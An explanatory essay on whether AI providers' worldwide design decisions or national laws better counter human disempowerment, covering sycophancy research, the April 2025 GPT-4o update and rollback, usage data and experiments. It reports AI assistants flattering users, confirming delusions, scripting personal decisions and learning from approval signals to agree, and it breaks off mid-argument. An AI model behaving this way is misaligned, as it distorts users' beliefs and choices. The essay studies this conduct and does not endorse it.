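# Worldwide AI design decisions and national law as ways to counter human disempowerment

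## The problem and the two kinds of remedy

In the literature on artificial intelligence, human disempowerment is the loss of people's influence over their societies, or over their own beliefs and choices, as AI systems take a larger part in both. Companies and governments can each try to counter it. A provider, a company that develops an AI model and offers it to users or other businesses, can change how the model behaves in every country where the product is available. A state can pass a law, but the law binds only where the state has authority and can enforce it. Providers' wider reach might make their decisions the stronger remedy, or it might make them dangerous to rely on. The answer depends largely on which loss is at stake, because researchers use "disempowerment" for two rather different ones.

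### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) present this as an alternative to the more familiar story in which AI systems seize power suddenly. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well at present, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. These systems serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The more important reason, according to the paper, is that none of these systems has ever been able to run without human labour and thought, so none could drift very far from what humans need. The paper calls this implicit alignment, which is easy to overlook because no one has lived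 in a society without it.

In the economy, workers' pay and consumer demand depend on each other. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, and firms make what sells. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does most of the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, households have less to spend, and production follows the demand of whoever has the money instead. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that keeps humans in charge of its decisions is likely to lose ground to a competitor that does not.

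Culture has had a cruder safeguard. Ideas needed human minds to spread, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. That safeguard weakens once AI systems also write, select and pass on cultural material. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can withhold cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to rentier states, which get more of their revenue from oil or other rents than from taxes. Rulers of these states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army while giving less attention to everyone else. A government funded by taxes on AI profits that kept order with automated policing would be in much the same position.

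Disempowerment may be relative, where people grow richer but have less and less say, or absolute, where they can't secure even necessities. It tends to spread, because money buys political influence and politics reshapes markets. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to protect people from another may only shift the burden.

According to the thesis, humans can be disempowered even if every AI system involved does exactly what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", and their proposals range from measuring human influence to international coordination. Legal remedies rely on responsive governments, so they become harder to obtain as governments become less responsive. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI use by the token (the unit of text that a language model processes),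 extends the rentier analogy to argue that governments should pass such a tax now, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia at least, but its argument about timing does not depend on that claim.

This argument rests on mechanisms and historical analogies, not measurement, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the process would run so smoothly. He objects that the thesis includes feedback that worsens the loss but none that checks it, and that it treats people as onlookers. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites of 1811 to the screenwriters who contested the use of AI in 2023. He also thinks it is wrong to assume that AI will spread roughly uniformly, since the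 European Union, China and the United States differ in their rules and in their capacity to enforce them. These objections cast more doubt on whether the process is inevitable than on its mechanism, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves believe that people can still intervene. Law is one of the main forms of organised resistance, and if Jedlička is right, its results will vary considerably between countries.

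*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Remedies could therefore include measures that don't change the AI models themselves.

### Situational disempowerment

Situational disempowerment happens to one person at a time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs of it. Under its definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions are out of line with those values. An exchange with an assistant is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person in any of these directions.

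Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An assistant might persuade her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might not distort the facts but press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic need above conservation. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest but, short of time, submit a public comment that the assistant wrote for her and that does not express her position.

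The definition excludes much of what people complain about in AI. Losing a skill counts only if the skill matters for seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values, so a person who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered by that loss. Deferring to advice does not count either, as long as the person's beliefs stay accurate and their judgements and actions stay true to their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals anyone's values, Sharma and colleagues mostly rate the potential for disempowerment. They record it as actual only where the user shows some sign of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

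They connect this individual harm to the larger process through competition. They expect people to compete with teams of a human and an AI assistant before competing with autonomous AI. If the work of these teams expressed values that humans working alone would not have expressed, and the teams still won because they were faster or more capable, important work would drift away from human values while humans were nominally still doing it. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* similarly suggests that people who rely more on AI advice may be more successful and so gain outsized influence.

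No one has tested this link. Two of the four people who propose it, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the proposal is hardly independent support for that paper's thesis. Sharma and colleagues also say that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment. For example, an assistant that never distorted anyone's judgement could still replace the people it advised.

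### An assistant that writes the script

One pattern in the Claude conversations, which Sharma and colleagues call complete scripting, can be used to compare the remedies on the same case. Users asked what to say to a romantic interest, and the assistant supplied the exact wording, the emojis and the timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users accepted the text with few or no changes and came back for the next instruction. The same happened in other conversations about break-ups, job applications and legal documents. Some users later regretted sending such messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

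Asking an assistant for a draft is ordinary and usually harmless. The worry is about decisions that depend on what the person values. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) mentions users who turn to ChatGPT for "deeply personal decisions". A provider could train its assistant to hand such decisions back by asking what the user wants to convey, and why, before offering any words. OpenAI had already announced something close to this in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which says that when a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should not give an answer but should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons. In August 2025 OpenAI described the new behaviour as "rolling out soon".

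A change like this is a design lever, which means a change to an AI system's training, instructions, filters, defaults or features that is meant to alter how the system affects its users. A legislature could instead pass a law requiring assistants to hand personal decisions back to users. That law would be a legal lever, as would a regulation, court order or treaty with the same purpose.

The idea that design can serve the same purpose as rules is older than language models. Reidenberg (1998), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that technical choices in network design, even default settings, impose rules on users alongside the rules that governments make. His title plays on *lex mercatoria*, the law that medieval merchants developed among themselves. Katyal (2026), in *Lex Reformatica*, uses Reidenberg's argument as a starting point for reforming technology policy.

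Neither lever works instantly. Before a user who asks for a script notices any difference, a provider has to:

1. find the pattern in real conversations and estimate how common it is;
2. decide what the assistant should do instead, and where ordinary help with writing ends;
3. train the model on the new behaviour or, as a quicker fix, rewrite the standing instructions that it receives with every conversation;
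4. test whether the behaviour holds up when users push back;
5. release the changed version.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a similar process, aimed at sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in conversations about relationships. Researchers sampled a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people wanted personal guidance. They identified the kinds of pushback that made Claude give way and built artificial training scenarios around them. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded them against its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The researchers then gave the new models part of a real conversation in which an older model had been sycophantic, to see whether they would change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often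 as Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the fall, because much else changed between the two models.

For a statute to make the same difference to the same user:

1. legislators have to agree that the practice is harmful enough to regulate, and define it in terms that a court can apply;
2. the bill has to pass, and its starting date has to arrive;
3. a regulator or court has to have authority over the provider, which may keep its staff and assets abroad;
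4. someone has to detect violations, by testing the assistant or following up complaints, and impose a penalty that the provider would rather avoid;
5. the provider has to change the product, which takes it through most of its own list as well.

A law on scripts affects users only through changes made by the provider's engineers, but it forces the provider to make those changes. Other laws, such as a token tax, require no change to any model. Voluntary design decisions and laws on scripts share a problem of definition. It is hard to write a rule that separates a birthday message to a user's mother from a message telling her that the user will not be at the wedding. A provider can draw the line with examples and redraw it in the next release, while a legislature has to put it into words and amend them if they turn out badly.

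### Reach, effect, control and failure

Comparisons of the two remedies can easily confuse reach with effect. Reach is how many people a decision applies to and where they are. Effect is how much the decision changes those people's disempowerment. Suppose a provider makes its assistant hand personal decisions back to users worldwide, but most users still get a script for what to say by asking for dialogue for a short story. The change would have enormous reach but little effect. A law in one small country could apply to far fewer people but affect them more, if a regulator tested for that workaround.

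Control over a measure lies with whoever can introduce, alter or withdraw it, which may be a product team, a parliament, or a government with enough power over the company to pressure it. When a measure fails, it also matters how many people are affected and whether anything else protects them in the meantime. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and later rolled it back. The company controlled both the update and the rollback, but that alone does not show whether users were well protected.

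People who favour design can argue that it is a stronger remedy than national law because it reaches everyone. University of Oslo lecture notes on Reidenberg list flexibility and a tendency to cross political borders as the main strengths of technical rules over legal ones. The thesis of gradual disempowerment supports this argument to some extent. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work much less well unless many countries adopt them, because the countries that adopt them may fall behind economies whose people have less say. A provider can apply one rule to all its users without waiting for a treaty.

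On the opposing view, this same reach is a reason for distrust. If one decision protects users in every country, one mistake or change of commercial strategy can remove that protection everywhere, and there may be nothing to replace it. Engineers would call the decision a single point of failure, meaning a component whose failure disables the whole system. National laws are slower and patchier, but there are many of them, and different people write and enforce them. A badly drafted statute on scripts in one country can leave the assistant's users elsewhere unaffected.

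## How one design decision reaches users in every country

When someone sends a message to ChatGPT, the app on their phone passes the text to a data centre, where the model writes an answer, and then displays that answer. The provider keeps the model on computers that it owns or rents, so users in Nigeria and Peru are talking to copies of the same model, and engineers can change the assistant for all of them by replacing those copies. Software on people's own devices changes more slowly because each user has to install the new version. Users of a centrally hosted model don't have to install anything, and many won't know that it has changed. Preparing a change can take months, but releasing it is nearly immediate.

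### Where a provider can make a change

A provider can change an assistant's training, standing instructions, filters, default settings or product features. Which of these it changes affects how soon users notice a difference and whether the change reaches people who use the model through another company. Many businesses build a provider's model into their own products through a connection called an API, and they can undo some of the provider's changes.

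| Point of change | Time until users notice | Can it differ by country? | Can business customers override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weeks or months to prepare, a day or two to release | Possible but costly, since it means running separate models | Partly, through their own instructions or further training, or by staying on an older version |
| System instructions | Minutes to hours | Easily | Yes, they usually write their own |
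| Safety classifiers | Hours for a stricter setting, longer for a new classifier | Easily | Usually only with the provider's consent |
| Default settings | Immediate, though providers often phase them in | Easily | Mostly, since they choose their own model and settings |
| Product features | Often months to build, moments to switch on | Easily | They can leave most of them out and build their own |

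Training changes the model itself. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and adjust its behavior in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT at the time. Engineers first trained the base model on examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

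A trained behaviour reaches every product that uses that version of the model, but a provider may run several versions at once. The software developer Willison (2025) points out that ChatGPT used a custom GPT-4o in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account. A business that had built its product on a different version would not have received ChatGPT's updates.

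Engineers can quickly rewrite the system instructions, often called the system prompt, but the model may follow them imperfectly. The instructions also apply only within the provider's own product. If OpenAI used ChatGPT's system prompt to make it leave personal decisions to users, a dating app built on the same model could still instruct it to write users' messages for them. Quick editing also carries risks, and xAI has blamed unauthorised edits for some notorious answers from its chatbot Grok.

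Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check messages or draft answers and block those in a forbidden category. A provider can replace a classifier or make it stricter without retraining the main model. Classifiers work best when the danger is visible in the text, as in instructions for making a bomb. They are less suited to the relationship scripts that some Claude users relied on, because a request for a message to an ex-partner looks much the same whether or not the message will express what the user values.

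Default settings determine what people get if they choose nothing. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, would become the default that week for everyone on its free plan and its cheap Go plan, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. Most users are on those plans, since only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for any subscription earlier in the year, as The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reported. Subscribers to the more expensive plans got an update to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is supposed to correct users when agreeing would mislead them. People in the same country can therefore get different models depending on how much they pay.

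Differences between countries are easiest to see in features. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) reports that subscribers in Europe had to wait until December 2026 for Dots, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks with a computer and connected apps, although some subscribers elsewhere already had it. Providers also withhold features from particular countries because of local law, which is called geoblocking. Central hosting lets a provider make a change worldwide, but the provider still decides whether to do so.

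### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This kind of influence can cause situational disempowerment.

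OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison called this explanation "relatively thin" and much preferred the longer account that followed on 2 May. In that account, OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. They wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

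One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. The results of reinforcement learning depend on the relative weight of each signal, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't easily check it because they have no access to the reward signals or their weights.

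OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their responses with everyone else's, the users who received the update seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in sessions that the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

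None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few testers, and it released the update.

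The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably encouraged the flattery. A model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on such a test.

After the release, OpenAI spent two days monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were to follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

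The fix reached users the same way the fault had, and the whole episode took about five days. The fix was quick partly because OpenAI still had an earlier model that behaved better. Training a new one would have taken longer. The rollback could change only future answers, so anyone who had already acted on ChatGPT's encouragement that weekend still had to deal with the consequences.

OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but some of them may not have opened the app between the release and the rollback. Neither of OpenAI's accounts estimates how many people received harmful advice. Users also had little warning. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it, and its release notes left out much of what had changed.

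OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, to test for sycophancy before release and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first, which would limit a new version's reach until more people had examined it. The company acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference" and said that users would be able to choose from several default personalities. The more widely users spread across these personalities, the fewer people a change to any one of them would affect.

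### A few providers, but not everyone

ChatGPT's audience has more than doubled since the GPT-4o update. In December 2026 OpenAI told journalists that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying customers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users. Meta claimed more than a billion monthly users for Meta AI in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns against comparing these numbers directly, because OpenAI counts weekly users and its competitors count monthly ones. Adding the numbers together would also be a mistake, because many people use more than one assistant.

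Web traffic allows a fairer comparison. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a report by the marketing firm Momentic, uses estimates from the analytics company Similarweb of visits to the websites of seven assistants. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all from companies based in California, together received 93% of these visits in October 2026. The shares below are percentages of visits to the seven sites, in October for the world and the US and in September for the other rows.

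| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56.6 | 24.7 | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| United States | 62.9 | 16.5 | 14.8 | 1.0 |
| India | 64.1 | 20.2 | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| Brazil | 65.1 | 26.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| United Kingdom | 68.2 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 62.6 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Japan | 55.6 | 35.5 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Italy | 43.5 | 44.8 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Russia | 43.6 | 13.7 | 4.5 | 32.1 |
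| China | 17.7 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 73.2 |

The Chinese row is misleading by itself because Momentic leaves out the main domestic assistants, such as Doubao and Qwen, and Doubao is larger in China than any of the seven. Momentic also leaves out Meta AI, which has no separate website of comparable size. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026) points out that web visits exclude use through phone apps, coding tools and APIs. Google can also steer people to Gemini from Android and its search engine. Counting all use could therefore change the ranking.

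A few providers also lead by other measures. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the OECD.AI team, covers 37 countries, most of them fairly rich, and finds that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sites account for essentially all visitors to chatbot websites. People who use another site almost always visit one of these three as well. Bug's *AI chatbot s najvećim rastom tržišnog udjela po zemljama* reports on the visits that AI tools send to other websites. By that measure, ChatGPT leads in 192 of 198 countries, although its average share fell from about 78% to 71% in a year.

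OpenAI's decisions now reach more people, even though ChatGPT's share of visits has fallen. ChatGPT received 76.5% of visits to the seven assistants in February 2025, when it had 400 million weekly users. By October 2026 its share had fallen by 20 percentage points, but its weekly users had tripled. Competition lets people switch assistants if they dislike a change, and sometimes they do. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT's growth slowed in autumn 2025 after a backlash against the GPT-5 model, though stronger competitors may also explain the slowdown.

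A few providers seem to determine how most consumer chatbots behave, at least outside China, but many people do not use them. Even 1.2 billion weekly users are only about one in seven people worldwide. In the 37 countries that the OECD.AI team studied, 28% of the population visited one of the three leading sites in January 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. The figure was 63% in Singapore. More than half of people aged 25 to 34 used the sites in February 2026, compared with only about 8% of those aged 65 and over. These figures are probably somewhat low because they exclude people who use only the apps.

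Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used generative AI of any kind in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The accompanying data in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) indicate that use was growing more than twice as fast in the North. Microsoft scales these estimates up from activity on its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) cautions that they are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The gap is still large, so a better assistant would currently bring more direct benefit to people in richer countries.

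When ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, almost 90% of them were outside the United States and Canada, according to Sensor Tower data cited by The Decoder. Mint's *ChatGPT crosses 100 million weekly users in India* reports that India alone had more than 100 million by February 2026, making it the largest market after the United States. A US law would therefore directly protect only a small minority of the people whom OpenAI's decisions in San Francisco could affect. But those decisions have little direct reach in the countries where OpenAI does not operate ChatGPT.

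### What a central change cannot reach

A provider can't update a copy of a model that someone else has downloaded. People can download open-weight models because the developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and alter. In November 2026, for example, Willison was experimenting with a version of Alibaba's Qwen on his own laptop. Alibaba can publish a better version, but it can't make him install it or remove the old one. He could also retrain his copy to behave in ways that Alibaba never intended.

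Many people use open-weight models through a website or another company's servers, and whoever runs those servers can update the model for all their users. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters and also runs its own assistant, so it can change the assistant's answers overnight while copies elsewhere stay the same. The web traffic figures count visits to DeepSeek's site and don't measure how many people use copies of its models elsewhere.

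Because of this independence, downloaded models already in use would not change if Anthropic or OpenAI found a reliable way to make its assistant hand personal decisions back to users. They would also be unaffected by a harmful update like the one to GPT-4o. People can use further training to weaken built-in restrictions, whether these are protections against harmful advice or the political censorship that the Chinese state expects of Chinese models.

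Older versions of hosted models cause a similar but more temporary problem. Businesses often keep a product on one fixed version of a model to make its behavior predictable, so a new default in ChatGPT doesn't reach their customers. The provider can eventually retire the old version and force these businesses to switch, which it can't do with an open-weight model.

Language also limits reach, even among people who use the newest version. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Relative to 2023 levels, its use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia. But a model can be much better in some languages than in others. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to improved performance in Asian languages, which suggests that weaker performance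 had been limiting use.

A change in an assistant's behaviour could be just as uneven across languages. If a provider trained its assistant on English conversations about break-ups and tested it mostly in English, Burmese speakers would get the release on the same day as everyone else, but it might help them less. They might also write to a partner or parent in ways the training examples didn't cover. Usage figures can't show how large this difference would be, so the provider would have to test the assistant in each language.

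Finally, AI affects people who never open a chatbot. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google is merging its AI-written answers with ordinary search. Google's decisions about those answers will therefore increasingly reach people who only wanted to look something up. Design decisions can also affect people who don't use the product at all. If OpenAI makes ChatGPT ask users what they really want to say when they have it write to their partners, the partners may benefit. But a job applicant whom an employer rejects with the help of an AI system probably won't benefit from a decision like this, because the employer decides what the system is for and can instruct it accordingly.

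## What a design change can alter and what only institutions can

People who think design is the stronger remedy can argue from reach to power in three steps:

1. A change to a leading assistant reaches nearly everyone.
2. The change makes each person it reaches less disempowered.
3. These gains add up to greater human influence over society.

A change to the design of a popular AI assistant can reach more people than most countries have citizens, although most people worldwide don't use even the most popular one. That reach could be enough to support the argument that a few product decisions in California could do more against disempowerment than any national law. It is less clear that the change would help each user, or that helping users one at a time would give people more say over their economies and governments.

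### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

A design change can only remove disempowerment that assistants cause or allow, so its effect depends on how much of that there is. Sharma, who worked at Anthropic, and colleagues looked for it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used Claude models to read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations that were very unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales, one for each part of the definition of situational disempowerment.

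| Scale | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The assistant lets a mistaken statistic pass | The assistant confirms a delusion, such as a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on a question of values | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it |
| Action distortion potential | The user asks for advice on minor decisions, such as whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

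Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases on each of the other two scales occurred in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations.

The combined rate of moderate and severe cases was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for society and culture and for health and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all conversations. A provider could therefore address much of the problem by changing how its assistant gives personal advice, without changing how it handles most other uses.

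Signs of actual disempowerment were even rarer than signs of the potential for it. About 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting or acting on a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed a user taking an action that did not fit their values. These figures are probably too low. Someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the assistant, and most users who had adopted a distorted belief showed no regret because they still held it.

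The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, so Opus and a human could still often disagree about whether a case is moderate or severe. The screening step also dropped slightly more than one in ten of the conversations it should have kept.

When Claude risked distorting a user's picture of reality, it was usually by agreeing too readily and seldom by making things up. Training can strengthen a model's tendency to agree, so designers can presumably use it to weaken that tendency too. But users had often asked for the agreement. Those who relied on Claude for moral verdicts nearly always requested them outright, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer. An assistant that told these users to decide for themselves would be withholding something they wanted.

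Users' ratings suggest the same thing. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, but above average where they had come to believe something false. A provider that trained its assistant to maximise approval could therefore make the problem worse, as OpenAI appears to have done with the GPT-4o update.

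In the same data, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the new models may have contributed. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

But the data can't show that the new models were responsible. The increase took several months, and a fault in a new model would probably have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating their conversations. Better models also make fewer basic mistakes. If users complained about fewer mistakes as a result, personal conversations would make up more of the remaining ratings even if nothing about those conversations had changed. More fundamentally, a transcript doesn't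 show what the same person would have believed or done with a different assistant, or with none. Someone who tells Claude that the neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years.

Sharma and colleagues ran one small test of something a provider controls, the use of a preference model. Developers train such a model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train assistants. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit answers that disempower the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and the researchers used a standard preference model to select the highest-scoring one. This selection did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. Ordinary training on people's preferences is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself, and a provider would have to target it directly.

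This design change would be easy to do badly. The model that graded the answers sometimes judged two answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on its judgments might learn to add the phrase while still making the decision for the user.

### Experiments that changed the assistant

Experiments can show cause and effect because researchers randomly assign each participant an assistant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* to study advice about conflicts between people. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, all in the United States.

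The researchers first tested 11 ordinary models for sycophancy. The models' answers endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models' answers sided with the poster 51% of the time.

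In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the forum and read a single reply, which either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The session took about 20 minutes, including the survey. All participants then rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing their own behaviour. The differences below are between people who got the sycophantic assistant and people who got the non-sycophantic one, on scales from 1 to 7.

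| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its label significantly changed these results. A provider that only made its assistant sound less friendly, or reminded users that they were talking to a machine, would probably achieve little. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies more highly and said they were more likely to come back (by about 13% in the live chat). A provider that removed sycophancy could therefore lose some business.

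The live chat is the strongest evidence that design affects users' judgement. Cheng and colleagues gave every participant the same underlying model and changed only its standing instructions, which a provider could rewrite quickly. But they compared two extremes. One set of instructions told the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would want an assistant that always sided against them, and switching from a sycophantic assistant to a balanced one would probably have a smaller effect.

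Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral assistant in the experiments because they had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. This is a problem for assistants that hand personal decisions back to users. A user who asks for help with an angry message, and gets only a question about what she wants to convey, might take the question as approval to send it.

It is also unclear how much the disapproving assistant reduced disempowerment as Sharma and colleagues define it. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit verdict provides a rough standard, and participants who doubted themselves were closer to it. In the live chat, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have become less confident in a judgment that was right. The disapproving assistant also supplied a moral verdict, just as the approving one did, so the verdict still wasn't the user's own.

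The experiments measured intentions immediately after a conversation, so they can't show whether anyone apologised the following week, or how months of such conversations would affect a person. Longer trials have produced less striking results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers varied whether participants typed or talked, how expressive the chatbot's voice was and what kinds of topics they discussed, to see how these affected loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot.

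In the abstract as revised in October 2025, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the chatbot versions they assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people turn to chatbots, chatbots make people lonely, or both. The lack of significant effects does not contradict the experiments on sycophancy, because Fang and colleagues mainly varied the manner and subject of the conversations, while Cheng and colleagues varied whether the assistant took the user's side. Cheng and colleagues also found that tone made little difference to users' judgement.

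Other trials of sustained use help only a little with design questions. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to either a companion chatbot or a comparison group. This tests the effect of using a chatbot at all, but a provider needs to know which kind to build. Sharma and colleagues cite two more trials from 2025, led by Hannah Rose Kirk and Lennart Luettgau, neither of which found discernible long-term benefits to users' wellbeing. According to the title of Luettgau's paper, people "readily follow personal advice from AI", which makes the quality of that advice more important.

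The experiments support a limited version of the claim that design helps each user. Changing what an assistant tells people about their own conduct can alter their judgement, at least for a few minutes. No trial has yet shown that an assistant designed to return decisions to users leaves them better informed or truer to their values several months later.

### What scale does to a small effect

Null results in trials of this size do not settle the matter, because an effect too small for a trial to detect could still be important across a billion users. Suppose a provider changes how its assistant discusses conflicts, and make four assumptions:

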